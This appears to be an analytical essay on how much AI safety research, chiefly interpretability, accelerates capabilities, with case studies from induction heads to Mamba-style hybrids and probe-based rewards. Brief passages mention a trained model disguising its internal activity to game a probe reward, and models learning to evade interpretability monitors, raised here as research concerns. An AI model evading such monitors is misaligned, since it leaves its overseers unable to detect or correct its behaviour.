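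Human-feedback training may also have sped up the development of reasoning models, an effect neither of them counted because it had not yet happened in January 2023. OpenAI had to develop software and experience for reinforcement learning on very large models to train language models on human feedback, and it later used reinforcement learning to train o1. If the human-feedback work brought the roughly tenfold gain from reasoning models forward by even two weeks, the effect would be larger than Christiano's entire estimate of his own contribution. Schulman's team had the expertise in reinforcement learning anyway, so the speedup may have been close to zero, but no public evidence settles the question.

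## Whether rare, large insights change the answer

Most safety papers have no visible effect on what AI systems can do, yet human-feedback training may have brought powerful AI forward by several weeks. This is a serious objection to the marginal view, because if a few ideas cause most progress, the tiny effect of a typical paper is poor evidence about the expected effect of the next one. Suppose that 999 papers in 1,000 change nothing and one brings powerful AI forward by a year. The average effect is then nearly nine hours per paper, even though the typical paper has no effect.

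Marius Hobbhahn and Lawrence Chan argue in *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?* (2023) that research findings are heavy-tailed, so a few publishing decisions will account for most of the impact. They warn that researchers who have published five minor results without doing harm shouldn't conclude that a major one will be harmless too. Even a much longer record would be weak evidence, because if each paper had a 1% chance of containing a major capability insight, there would still be a 37% chance that 100 papers contained none.

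### How concentrated past progress was

The objection assumes that a few ideas cause most progress. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach and colleagues tested this for pre-training by measuring the gains from individual ideas. They began with ablations on a Transformer with only 3.6 million parameters, replacing one part of the model with an older alternative and measuring how much more compute it then needed to reach the same accuracy.

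| Change | Compute-equivalent gain |
|---|---|
| Newer learning-rate schedules | under 1.05x |
| Newer activation function (SwiGLU instead of GeLU) | 1.17x |
| Newer way of encoding word positions (rotary instead of sinusoidal) | 1.44x |
| Newer optimiser (AdamW instead of SGD) | 1.67x |
| Normalising a layer's inputs instead of its outputs | 1.87x |

None of these changes reached 2x, and they overlapped. Four changes that should have given 3.55x between them gave 1.33x.

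Gundlach and colleagues then trained Transformers and LSTMs of many sizes, up to 29 million and 20.5 million parameters. For each design they fitted a curve to the best results at each level of compute *C*:

*L* − 1.9 = *A* × *C*<sup>−α</sup>

*L* is the model's error in predicting text, and 1.9 is their estimate of the error that no model can remove. A larger α means the error falls faster as compute grows. They found an α of 0.093 for the Transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM. Setting the two errors equal shows that the Transformer's gain is proportional to *C*<sup>1 − 0.067/0.093</sup>, or *C*<sup>0.28</sup>, and grows about 1.9-fold with every tenfold increase in compute. A Transformer without the later improvements had an α of 0.089, so those improvements barely changed α.

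Extending the curves to the compute of 2023 models gives this reconstruction of progress since the LSTM:

| Source of progress | Gain | Share of total on a logarithmic scale |
|---|---|---|
| Switch from LSTM to Transformer | 352x | 72% |
| Correction of Kaplan's rule for model size and data | 3.7x | 16% |
| Everything else they counted | 2.6x | 12% |
| Total | about 3,360x | 100% |

Two innovations thus account for 88% of the reconstructed gains. If AI progress generally looks like this, the objection is right about its premise.

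The exact total is very uncertain. The LSTM experiments stopped below 10<sup>17</sup> operations, and the 2023 models used about 10<sup>22</sup>, so the estimate assumes that the curves hold over five further orders of magnitude. Ho, in Epoch AI's newsletter, calls this extrapolation heroic. When Gundlach and colleagues changed the difference between the two slopes by 25% in either direction, keeping the error at 10<sup>16</sup> operations fixed, the total ranged from 485x to 35,860x. The two big innovations still accounted for most of the total.

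The result also depends on where the count begins. Since the switch to the Transformer, the reconstructed progress is only about 10x and the largest single step is 3.7x, so by this count no single pre-training insight between 2018 and 2023 produced a tenfold gain.

One possible exception is mixture of experts, a design in which only part of the network runs on each word. Gundlach and colleagues credit it with a 2x gain, based on earlier studies. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) cites two newer estimates, 7x at 10<sup>22</sup> operations and 20x at 10<sup>20</sup>. The estimates differ on the size of the gain, but in both it grows with compute. If they are roughly right, mixture of experts is another very large pre-training insight, and progress was even more concentrated than the reconstruction suggests.

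The reconstruction leaves out improvements in training data. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, took a public model recipe and a public collection of text for each year from 2019 to 2025 and trained models on different combinations of them. At 10<sup>19</sup> operations, newer data gave a gain of 12.0x and newer recipes 3.7x, measured on ten fairly easy benchmarks. They did not divide the data gain into separate ideas, but much of it came from larger web scrapes and better filtering, which sounds more like steady engineering than one large insight. Patel and Han think careful filtering may matter less for large models, which have room to learn from mediocre text too.

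Post-training is also missing from the ablation table, and large gains seem more common there. Reasoning training gave a gain of roughly 10x, and according to Epoch AI's summary, Davidson and colleagues usually estimated gains of between 5x and 30x for individual post-training techniques. They studied techniques that were already known to work, often on the tasks that best suited those techniques, so an average new technique would do much worse. Still, much safety research concerns post-training, so the small gains in the table may be too reassuring.

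### Amodei's compute multipliers

In Amodei's account, progress inside frontier companies is less concentrated. He describes frequent gains of about 1.2x, occasional ones of 2x and rare ones of 10x. In January 2025 he guessed that these combined to about 4x a year, compared with the 1.68x a year his team had estimated in 2020.

At 4x a year, five years of progress come to about 1,000x. If one discovery was worth 10x, it supplied a third of that progress on a logarithmic scale. The remaining 100x would take about 25 gains of 1.2x, or between six and seven doublings. On these numbers, a company that missed the 10x discovery would still have made most of the progress on that scale.

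In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Byrnes doubts Amodei's figure of 4x a year because seven years at that rate would give about 16,000x, which he finds impossible to believe. A commenter replied that Amodei had given a current rate and had not applied it to all seven years. Byrnes changed the wording slightly, but still thinks Amodei's description implies at least 3,000x, since three tenfold discoveries alone would give 1,000x.

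His explanation is that Amodei counts some gains twice. Suppose a company's chips run at 60% of their theoretical speed. The company buys more chips, the connections between them become a bottleneck, and the figure drops to 40%. Engineers who find a clever way to get it back to 60% may call this a 1.5x gain, but they have only restored the earlier efficiency, and the company has already counted the new chips as growth in compute. Published figures support this explanation. A commenter listed large training runs from 2019 to 2025 that used between 30% and 55% of their chips' theoretical speed, so years of engineering had mostly kept efficiency from falling.

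Byrnes admits that Amodei knows far more about training language models than he does. Amodei may also be counting better data, or improvements that his company has never published. But if Byrnes is right, many of the frequent small gains are maintenance, and lasting progress depends more on the rare large ones.

Byrnes also gives an example of several moderate improvements multiplying into a large one. In 2019, OpenAI spent about $43,000 training GPT-2. Seven years later, a small public project called nanochat matched its performance on reasoning and knowledge tests for $73, about 600 times less. Byrnes guesses that cheaper hardware contributed 6x, better learning algorithms 5x, engineering 2.5x and better data 8x. No category reaches 10x in his estimate, and each contains many separate ideas. However, both networks are Transformers, so the comparison leaves out the gain from the Transformer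 itself, the largest known insight.

### When a rare insight outweighs a small, certain gain

For a single paper, the importance of the tail depends on its probability. Take the slower pace from earlier, at which effective compute grows 12.3x a year and doubles every 101 days. A tenfold insight is worth 335 days and a certain 2% gain is worth 2.9 days. If *p* is the probability that the paper contains the insight, the two contribute equally to the expected shift when

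*p* × 335 = 2.9, so *p* ≈ 0.9%

If *p* is above 0.9%, most of the expected acceleration comes from the unlikely insight. The threshold doesn't depend on the pace of progress, because a faster pace reduces both numbers of days by the same proportion.

Rediscovery raises the threshold, because it limits the shift from a large insight but rarely the shift from a 2% gain.

| Time until others find the tenfold insight | Largest shift | Probability at which it equals a certain 2% gain |
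|---|---|---|
| a year or more | 335 days | 0.9% |
| 180 days | 180 days | 1.6% |
| 60 days | 60 days | 4.8% |
| 30 days | 30 days | 9.6% |

Large insights may also be easier to rediscover than small ones. Forethought argues that an algorithm whose advantage grows with scale becomes more obvious as developers train larger models. If nobody had invented the Transformer by 2026, even a badly built one might beat an LSTM by 100x instead of 1,000x, and researchers would almost certainly notice. Someone would still have to think of trying it, but they would need less skill and luck to see that it works. A 2% gain, by contrast, is easily lost in experimental noise and could go unnoticed for years.

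The record does not support a probability anywhere near 0.9% for an ordinary paper. A generous count of tenfold insights from 2017 to 2024 would include the Transformer, reasoning training and mixture of experts. If researchers published 10,000 relevant papers a year, a round number chosen for illustration, the rate would be three insights in 80,000 papers, or about 0.004%. Multiplying that rate by 335 days gives 18 minutes per paper.

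Few safety papers offer a guaranteed 2% gain, though. In the earlier example based on Christiano's estimate, the average safety paper brought AI forward by about five minutes. A tenfold insight contributes more in expectation than a guaranteed gain that small if its probability exceeds one in 100,000. So rare insights probably account for much of the expected side effect of safety papers, but that effect is still small.

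The five-minute average already includes these insights, because Christiano credits safety researchers with a share of all progress, including large discoveries. If a safety paper is 30% as likely as a capability paper to contain a tenfold insight, its expected contribution from such insights falls from 18 minutes to about five. The close match with Christiano's figure is partly luck, since both calculations use round numbers. A heavy tail means that nearly all the acceleration comes from a few papers, but the match shows that the tail doesn't by itself raise the average.

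The average rises if safety researchers find more than their share of the large insights. If their papers were three times as likely as capability papers to contain one, the expected acceleration would be 54 minutes per paper, or 38 days a year from 1,000 papers. If others would have found each insight within 60 days anyway, the acceleration would still be almost a week a year.

### Why deep understanding might produce such insights

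The case for a larger share rests mainly on interpretability, the study of how neural networks compute their answers. Lucius Bushnaq, an interpretability researcher, argues in comments published with Hobbhahn and Chan's essay that interpretability has done little for capabilities because researchers are still very bad at it. He thinks they probably need to understand language models well enough to write one as good as GPT-2 by hand, in ordinary code and without training, to align a model reliably and detect deception.

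People with that much understanding would probably also see how to build better models. Bushnaq notes that researchers found current designs mostly through guesswork, and he sees little sign that these designs are close to the best possible with the available chips and data. He does not expect theory to split into one branch for making AI powerful and another for giving it the right goals, just as quantum mechanics did not split into separate branches for reactors and bombs.

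Nate Soares of MIRI reached a similar conclusion in *If interpretability research goes well, it may get dangerous* (2023). He wanted the field to grow and guessed that it was not yet close to insights that would significantly improve capabilities. But he expected that if it ever made a real difference to safety, researchers would find serious capability improvements first. He thought they would have to start working in private before that happened.

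If this is right, a hundred harmless papers from a field that understands little are weak evidence about a paper written once the field understands a lot. For a few papers, the probability of a tenfold insight could rise from 0.004% to several percent without any sign of this in earlier papers. Hobbhahn and Chan give the example of superposition, in which networks seem to store more concepts than they have neurons by letting the concepts overlap. They suggest that a breakthrough in understanding superposition might cut the compute that Transformers need by a factor of ten, depending on the kind of solution.

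### Reasons for doubt

One reason for doubt is that knowledge of what a network has learned may not help anyone train a better one. In his 2019 essay "The Bitter Lesson", the AI researcher Rich Sutton reviewed attempts to build human knowledge into AI systems by hand. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) summarises the essay as saying that breakthroughs came more often from simple algorithms that could use more compute. An engineer who discovers how a language model does arithmetic could build that mechanism into the next model, but a larger model would probably learn it anyway.

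Sutton's lesson applies less well to insights into learning itself. People designed the Transformer, and it succeeded because it made better use of compute than the LSTM did. Someone who understood why training is inefficient might find another such general improvement. Bushnaq's argument therefore depends on interpretability explaining how networks learn, not only what particular networks have learned.

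Even then, such improvements are hard to find. A commenter on Hobbhahn and Chan's essay argued that researchers who are not trying to improve training are unlikely to do so by accident, since many people are trying and find it difficult. In the same essay, the safety researcher Stephen Casper notes that methods for making networks easier to interpret have usually made them less capable. Another commenter replied that the physicists who first studied nuclear fission were not trying to make weapons either. That example shows that one field can change another by accident, but not how often this happens.

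Safety researchers may also lack the compute to recognise a large gain, because some gains become large only at scale. The best evidence is mixed. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) catalogued 36 pre-training innovations adopted by the developers of Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, two leading open models of 2024, and estimated the compute behind the experiments in each innovation's original paper. About half needed no more compute than it took to train GPT-2. The Transformer's inventors trained all their models on a single machine with eight chips, but the correction of Kaplan's rule took about 2,600 times as much compute as the Transformer.

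A well-funded academic group could therefore have found the most valuable idea on the list, though perhaps not the correction to Kaplan's rule. Barnett's figures leave out failed experiments and later tests at larger scale, so they understate the compute used. The compute needed also grew about 2.5x a year among innovations that required a significant amount. Small groups may find it harder to make such discoveries in future, or at least to show that they matter.

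Universities produced seven of the 36 innovations and companies produced the rest. None came from a safety paper. But with a sample this small, safety research could still be the source of up to about 8% of such innovations (at 95% confidence), well above the roughly 3% implied by Christiano's estimate. The catalogue also excludes post-training, so it would not include human feedback, the best-known contribution from safety researchers.

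Another commenter, replying to Soares, questioned whether interpretability would advance through great insights at all. Cars, guns and software libraries improved through thousands of small changes by the people who used them, and interpretability tools might do the same. In that case, perhaps no single paper would ever bring AI forward by months, but the total effect could still be large. The commenter thought the tools might bring capabilities forward by six months over five years, and considered that worthwhile if everyone could then look inside their models.

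### When the benefits are heavy-tailed too

The same papers may also bring the largest benefits. Hobbhahn and Chan say this makes the heavy-tail argument hard to apply, since a breakthrough on superposition could make language models much easier to understand as well as cheaper. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher, also expects the field's value for safety and for capabilities to rise together, and thinks its effect is still far better than that of most capability research.

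Suppose a major insight has 100 times the capability side effect of an ordinary paper and 100 times the safety benefit. If the ordinary paper was worth publishing, so is the major insight, although misjudging either of its effects would do 100 times as much damage. Rare, large insights change the decision only if the side effect grows faster than the benefit as insights get larger. That could happen if companies can use an insight to train better models within weeks, while safety researchers need years to turn it into a reliable test for deception.

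Authors could act on this more easily if they could recognise the exceptional papers in advance. Hobbhahn and Chan consider foundational insights the riskiest, because they can lead to major changes in how developers design and train models. They see less risk in methods that detect whether a network represents a particular concept, and very little in finding one more example of a known kind of mechanism. Bushnaq doubts that anyone can reliably tell which insights will help safety more than capabilities, and expects that the answer will often become clear only years after publication. His doubt is most convincing for theories of how networks learn, because nobody knows what their applications will be. For a paper that describes one more mechanism in an existing model, the average of a few minutes is probably still a good guide.

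## Interpretability research as a test case

In March 2022, Anthropic published an analysis of a small mechanism that language models use to continue repeated text. Nine months later, a group mainly at Stanford cited it as motivation for a new kind of language model, designed to handle long texts with less computation than the Transformer. This is probably the best-documented case of interpretability influencing capability research, and enough time has passed to judge its effects.

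In *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?*, Hobbhahn and Chan describe three routes from interpretability to capabilities. A paper may contain an insight that directly improves a network, motivate someone else's capability research, or supply tools that let developers change and test their models faster. In 2023 they knew of no attempt to make a network more interpretable that had also made it more capable. But two capability papers had cited Anthropic's analysis as a core motivation, which their authors confirmed.

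### Induction heads

A Transformer handles text as a sequence of tokens, and its attention heads let each token take in information from earlier ones. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, studied heads that continue a repeated sequence. If "Potter" came after "Harry" earlier in a text, these heads make "Potter" more likely after the next "Harry". Two heads in different layers do this together:

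1. A head in an earlier layer copies information about each token into the token after it. The model's record for "Potter" now also shows that "Harry" came before it.
2. A head in a later layer, the induction head itself, starts from the current "Harry" and searches for a record with "Harry" as the preceding token. It finds "Potter" and raises the probability that "Potter" comes next.

The rule works for any pair of tokens, even one that never appeared in training. Olsson and colleagues therefore identified induction heads by running models on repeated sequences of random tokens. They counted a head as an induction head if it attended to the token that followed the current token's previous occurrence and made that token more likely to be predicted.

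"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" proposes that induction heads may account for most in-context learning, the ability to use earlier parts of a text to predict later ones. This ability also lets users teach a model a task by putting a few examples in the prompt. In the Transformers studied, induction heads formed early in training, just as in-context learning improved sharply. Disabling the heads in small models greatly reduced in-context learning, but the evidence for large models was only correlational. The work was motivated by safety, in the hope that understanding a model's internal structures would help researchers fix present problems and anticipate future ones.

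### From a diagnostic task to H3 and Hyena

With attention, a model compares every token with every earlier one, so the compute needed for *N* tokens grows with *N*<sup>2</sup>. State space models avoid this by updating a fixed-size summary with each token. In 2022 they did well on audio and time series but poorly on language. In *Hungry Hungry Hippos*, Fu, Dao and colleagues (2022) looked for the reason with two small tasks, chosen because Olsson and colleagues had linked tasks of this kind to in-context learning. In the induction-head task, a special token appears twice in a sequence, and the model has to recall what came after it the first time. In associative recall, the model has to remember several pairs and complete one of them.

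Existing state space models did badly on both tasks. Fu and colleagues concluded that these models couldn't reliably retrieve what followed a particular event or compare tokens far apart, and they designed a layer called H3 to do both. One part of H3 holds the last few tokens, and another stores information for the rest of the sequence. H3 compares tokens by multiplying the outputs of these parts by other signals from the text. For a sequence of *N* tokens with *d* numbers per token, the compute the layer needs grows with *d*<sup>2</sup>*N* + *dN* log *N*. Going from 8,192 to 16,384 tokens quadruples the compute needed for attention but only slightly more than doubles it for H3.

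Fu and colleagues then trained models of about 125 million parameters on web text. They measured perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely next tokens a model is choosing between, so lower is better.

| Design | Accuracy on the induction-head task | Perplexity without attention | Perplexity with two attention layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| S4D | 35.6% | 24.9 | not reported |
| Gated State Spaces | 6.8% | 24.0 | 19.8 |
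| H3 | 100% | 21.0 | 19.6 |

An ordinary Transformer solved the task perfectly and had a perplexity of 20.6. H3 alone came close to that perplexity, and H3 with two attention layers beat it. At 1.3 billion parameters, this hybrid generated text up to 2.4 times as fast as a Transformer.

Interpretability research gave Fu and colleagues a reason to believe that recall explained the gap and a test for it that took little compute, but it did not supply a component of H3. They describe the H3 layer as loosely inspired by linear attention, an older approximation to attention. They also credit associative recall to a 2016 paper by Jimmy Ba and colleagues, so a similar test was available before Anthropic's work.

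The small-scale test is partly an example of Hobbhahn and Chan's third route, faster iteration. Training a two-layer model on sequences of 30 tokens takes almost no compute, whereas each 125-million-parameter model in the table needed 50 billion tokens of text. But the results suggest a limit to the test's value. Gated State Spaces barely beat the 5% expected from guessing on the induction-head task, yet with two attention layers it came within 0.2 points of the H3 hybrid. The attention layers apparently supplied most of what the other layers lacked, so building recall into the other layers gained little.

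In *Hyena Hierarchy*, Poli, Massaroli and colleagues (2023) made the recall tasks harder, for example with larger vocabularies, and used them to choose among possible layers. Their layer, Hyena, alternates multiplications with filters as long as the text and includes H3 as a special case. At 335 million parameters, Hyena matched a Transformer's perplexity with 20% less training compute. The layer ran about 100 times as fast as optimised attention on texts of 64,000 tokens.

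Needing 20% less compute is a compute-equivalent gain of 1.25. If this had held at the frontier, it would have been worth about 32 days at the older pace of 12.3x a year. It probably did not hold, since *Mamba* (Gu and Dao, 2023) compared designs with a better Transformer recipe and reported that its own model was the first without attention to match that recipe.

### What Mamba kept

Earlier state space models, including H3, update their running summary by the same rule for every token. This makes it hard to store an important name and ignore the filler words around it. In Mamba, the current token determines how much of the summary to keep and what to add, a mechanism Gu and Dao call selection.

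"Mamba: Linear-Time Sequence Modeling with Selective State Spaces" motivated selection with the induction-head task and with selective copying, in which a model must reproduce certain tokens scattered at random among irrelevant ones. On selective copying, an older state space layer scored 18.3%. Using that layer inside H3's design raised the score to 57.0%, while adding selection to it without H3's design raised the score to 97.0%. On the induction-head task, Mamba was trained on sequences of 256 tokens and still answered perfectly on sequences of a million tokens. No other method worked beyond twice its training length.

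Mamba builds directly on H3. Tri Dao co-led both projects, and Mamba's basic block merges the H3 block with a standard part of the Transformer. But selection, the idea that made Mamba much better, did not depend on induction heads. The selective copying task exposes the same weakness and goes back to a 2019 paper. H3 soon fell behind. In Gu and Dao's tests of common-sense reasoning and similar skills, the 2.7-billion-parameter H3 hybrid averaged 58.0%, compared with 59.1% for Pythia, a Transformer of nearly the same size, and 63.3% for Mamba.

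Some of H3's influence came from the software written to make it fast, which would have helped even without interpretability research on induction heads. *Advancing Intelligent Sequence Modeling* (2025), a survey, traces later software for running models like H3 efficiently on graphics chips to FlashConv, which Fu and colleagues wrote for it.

### Testing the 2023 forecast

In September 2023, *Interpretability Externalities Case Study* presented H3 as the first real example of a worry that had been mostly theoretical. It forecast that H3 and Hyena would probably not make advanced AI arrive much sooner, and that this type of architecture was unlikely to become the state of the art.

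H3 and Hyena did not. But by 2026 several leading open-weight models had replaced most of their attention layers with relatives of Mamba. Nvidia's *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) describes a 550-billion-parameter model that combines attention with Mamba-2, Mamba's successor. It generates text five times as fast as other top open models, with about the same accuracy. The smaller model in *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) is up to 2.2 times as fast as OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS-120B, and more accurate on a wide range of tasks. According to *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), the smallest is 2.2 times as fast as one model of similar size and 3.3 times as fast as another.

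Alibaba's Qwen3.5 uses another design, Gated DeltaNet. It has three Gated DeltaNet layers for every full attention layer, in versions of up to 397 billion parameters (*Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models*, 2026). Moonshot refined this design into Kimi Delta Attention, which lets different parts of the memory fade at different rates (*Linear Attention Architectures*, 2026). *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) reports that switching from Gated DeltaNet to Kimi Delta Attention improved mathematics scores by about 2 to 6 percentage points in models of 5 to 15 billion parameters. Both designs use less compute than full attention, and the comparison doesn't measure the gain over full attention.

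So the forecast was right about the two papers and too pessimistic about the type of architecture, at least for open-weight models. Nobody outside OpenAI, Anthropic and Google can say whether those companies' best models use such layers. Moonshot invented Kimi Delta Attention, but that alone doesn't show that Kimi K3.1 Pro, the leading open-weight model, uses it.

All these models keep some full attention. *FG²-GDN* (2026) gives the usual reason, that a fixed-size summary can hold only a limited amount of information and some tasks need direct comparisons between tokens. The H3 hybrid had already combined the two kinds of layer in 2022, with good results.

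### How much of the gain belongs to interpretability

The reported gains are mostly in text generation speed. *NVIDIA Nemotron 3* (2025) explains that an attention layer must store data for every earlier token, while a Mamba-2 layer stores a constant amount. For a later model in the series, *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) attributes the speed-up to Mamba-2, producing several tokens per step, and exchanging less data between parts of the network.

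Faster generation can still advance the frontier, because reinforcement learning has a model generate huge numbers of answers during training. Suppose generating answers takes a quarter of all training compute and hybrid layers make it 2.2 times as fast. The same training then needs about 14% less compute. This is a 1.16x gain, or about 14 days of progress at 41x a year. The one-quarter share is invented, and the calculation attributes the whole speed-up to the hybrid layers.

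Anthropic's paper deserves credit for only a small part of this. Gated DeltaNet draws on two lines of work. One goes back through Mamba-2 to H3. The other is older than the induction-head paper and includes linear attention, from 2020, and DeltaNet, which *Neural Attention Search Linear* (2026) dates to 2021. *Neural Attention Search Linear* also reports that current linear-attention layers usually pass their inputs through a short filter over neighbouring tokens, similar to the part of H3 that holds the last few tokens. Later designers might have taken this filter from H3, but they could easily have taken it from elsewhere, since Gu and Dao call H3's version a standard local convolution.

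The induction-head test has outlasted H3, and *Context-Selective State Space Models* (2025) still used an induction-head task to evaluate a new design. If Anthropic's paper brought the hybrids forward by a month, through the test and the motivation together, the 14-day lead in the example would have lasted a month. A month seems like a high estimate, since associative recall and selective copying were already available and several groups were working on cheaper attention.

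### How researchers read the case in 2023

Lawrence Chan, replying to the case study, said that earlier capability papers had also credited interpretability and that, as far as Chan knew, none had contributed to state-of-the-art models. Chan thought Sutton's "Bitter Lesson" applied to almost all attempts to build extra structure into networks. Chan argued that H3 should barely change anyone's mind because so few capability advances last that any single case provides little evidence, though one that did last could have a very large effect.

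The hybrids make the first part of this reply seem weaker, because an architecture that Chan could reasonably have expected to fade now works in models with hundreds of billions of parameters. But they support the second part, because this line of research looked like a probable dead end in 2023, and an author who had used it then to estimate the side effects of interpretability would have counted its effect as zero.

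Another commenter thought that interpretability was bad on balance. The commenter expected capability researchers to make more use of any general insight, because alignment is harder than improving capabilities and has fewer people working on it. Papers using interpretability for capabilities already far exceeded those using it for alignment in number and quality. The commenter could name only one new alignment method, activation addition, and others in the discussion added inference-time intervention and a technique for editing a model's stored facts. The commenter wanted researchers to study something narrower, such as how models represent values, because any use of the results would probably help alignment.

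This count is little guide to the size of the effects. H3 and Hyena both count as capability gains, but neither has an established effect on a frontier model. A participant in the discussion also pointed out that the conclusion doesn't follow from capabilities being easier. One more way to make models more capable may add almost nothing if there are many, while a single workable way to align them could be extremely valuable if there are hardly any.

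Nanda thought that interpretability was still fairly far from being dangerous. In the comments on the case study, he argued that the value of a thriving academic field outweighed some capability side effects and that serious barriers to publishing would be toxic to the field. He also expected a benefit when capability researchers switched to interpretability. But in *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?*, he named the induction-head case as the kind of direct effect that concerned him, and suggested asking whether a result would help capability researchers without improving anyone's understanding of models. Anthropic's paper easily passes that test, because its main contribution was a better understanding of models.

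H3 is plainly capability research by Hendrycks and Mazeika's criteria, because its purpose is efficiency. The induction-head paper is harder to classify, because Olsson and colleagues did not try to improve any model. A researcher could find no change on any recommended benchmark and still publish the idea that motivates someone else's architecture.

### Using a model's internals in training

Since then, some researchers have tried to use interpretability in training itself, which would make it a capability tool more directly than H3 did. *Intentionally designing the future of AI*, from the interpretability company Goodfire, describes a programme for controlling what a model learns from each example. In its illustration, a model trained on arithmetic solutions written in the style of a pirate gets better at arithmetic but also starts talking like a pirate. Interpretability tools can split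 this change into labelled parts, and Goodfire wants developers to keep the arithmetic and discard the pirate style. Deleting the pirate part fails because the model learns it another way, but Goodfire reports that other algorithms can separate the two.

Goodfire hopes this approach will let models learn more from each example and let developers correct them with written comments instead of a single score. If so, post-training would need less data and compute. But Goodfire acknowledges that its current techniques mostly shape fairly simple behaviours and that the long answers models write during reinforcement learning are a serious obstacle.

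The company's best-known result concerns hallucinations, false statements that a model presents as fact. Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026), in *Features as Rewards*, worked with Gemma-3-12B-IT, a small open-weight model from Google. They used probes, which are simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity:

1. One probe finds the factual claims in an answer, and another estimates how likely each claim is to be false.
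2. When a claim looks false, the model has to decide whether to keep, retract or correct it.
3. Further probes grade the retraction or correction, and reinforcement learning rewards the model for good ones. These probes read a frozen copy of the original model, so the model in training can't earn a reward by disguising its own activity.

The complete system, which generated 32 versions of each correction and kept the best, cut hallucinations by 58%. Of that reduction, 35 points came from inserting corrections into the answer as the model wrote it, which made later errors less likely. Another 13 came from the corrections fixing false claims, and only 10 came from the trained model making fewer false claims. The original model, with the same monitoring and inserted corrections but no extra training, cut hallucinations by roughly 31%.

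Performance on standard benchmarks stayed about the same, so there was no capability gain by the narrower definition, but there was one by the commercial definition, since customers will pay for a model that invents fewer facts. The finding most relevant to capabilities is probably that grading a correction with probes was about 90 times cheaper than with the original grader, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro with web search. If 100,000 grades from Gemini cost $9,000, the same number from probes would cost $100. Developers would still have to pay for Gemini's labels to train the probes, and grading is only part of the cost of training the model.

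If probes could grade other qualities that are hard to check, such as whether an argument is sound, they might extend reinforcement learning beyond mathematics and programming. That would be a much larger capability gain than reducing hallucinations. Prasad and colleagues present their method as suitable for open-ended tasks in general, but they demonstrated it on one task and one small model.

### Who could use it

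Many safety researchers object to this work because training against interpretability tools might produce models that evade them. Nanda (2026), in *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training*, replied that the research is reasonable and that nobody yet knows how serious the problem is. He also argued that frontier laboratories are unlikely to adopt such methods soon, because changing their highly optimised training software would be a "massive pain" and would require a major gain and strong internal support.

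A commenter disagreed about the difficulty, estimating that adding a probe's score to the reward would take a few days. Nanda conceded that this version would be only "fairly annoying", and later noted that the reward models used in human-feedback training are essentially probes on a model's final layer. Laboratories that have worked with those models already have much of the necessary software. Methods that repeatedly retrain the probe, or change the model's internal activity during training, would be harder to add, though the commenter thought regular retraining was manageable too. The engineering may therefore delay a frontier gain from the simplest methods by weeks, but laboratories' doubts about whether the methods are worth using could delay it much longer.

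Nanda, who works at Google DeepMind, also doubted that Goodfire could make much money from frontier laboratories, because there are only about five and none would pay much more for a method than it would cost to rediscover. He guessed that rediscovering a method would cost at most $25 million, and probably far less. If he is right, a frontier laboratory could develop the method without Goodfire's papers, which would mainly save it some time. He thought companies adapting open-weight models were more likely customers, because there are many more of them and they tend to have less expertise and more specialised needs.

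## What happens when a safety paper helps followers catch up

A developer three months behind the frontier can gain a great deal from a technique that every leading laboratory already uses. Suppose the leader has 190 units of effective compute, a follower has 100, and each doubles every 3.3 months (the older pace of 12.3x a year). The follower is then about three months behind. A safety team now publishes a method that the leader already has and the follower lacks, so the leader stays at 190. If the method doubles the follower's effective compute, the follower moves to 200 and the whole gap closes. If it adds 5%, the follower moves to 105 and the gap shrinks by about a week.

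On the faster trend of 41x a year, a doubling equals 68 days of progress instead of 101, so a follower 93 days behind would still be 25 days behind after adopting the method.

Both results assume that the follower can use the method at once. Epoch AI's essay *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) points out that copying an innovation may require a new training run of perhaps three months, during which the leader moves on. Post-training methods are quicker to adopt because they don't need a new base model. For example, Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes K3.1 Pro as the existing Kimi K3 with much more post-training. Much safety research concerns post-training, so followers can probably use it sooner than a change to pre-training.

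The effect also depends on which follower adopts the method. The date when anyone can download a given capability depends only on the best open-weight model. In December 2026, Raschka put Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind the frontier and Amazon's Ergo 177 days behind. If Moonshot already had a method that would double Amazon's effective compute, publishing it would bring Ergo to within 76 days of the frontier. Ergo would then be the best open-weight model, 17 days closer to the frontier than Kimi. A 5% gain for Amazon alone would leave Ergo about 170 days behind, which is still behind Kimi, so the download date would not change.

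### How far behind followers are

Raschka measures a model's lag as the number of days since a proprietary model first had the same score. By this measure, Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind at release and DeepSeek-R1 was 130. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its parameters came out on 4 November, and 93 days behind by 3 December only because 29 days had passed. These variations are too large for a one-week catch-up gain to be visible in the data.

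The blogger scaling01, in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, distinguishes this backward-looking gap from a forward-looking one, the time a follower needs to reach the leader's present level. The two gaps are equal if both developers progress at the same pace. But if the leader's effective compute doubles every 3.3 months and the follower's every five, a backward-looking gap of three months corresponds to a forward-looking gap of four and a half. A technique that doubles effective compute would save this follower five months, and a slower follower would gain more time from the same paper.

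Other measurements mostly give longer lags than Raschka's. Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models had trailed by an average of four months since January 2026 on its general capability index. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry, 2026) reports a longer lag in cybersecurity. It found that the leading open-weight model in October, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, matched the scores the best closed models had reached six to seven months earlier.

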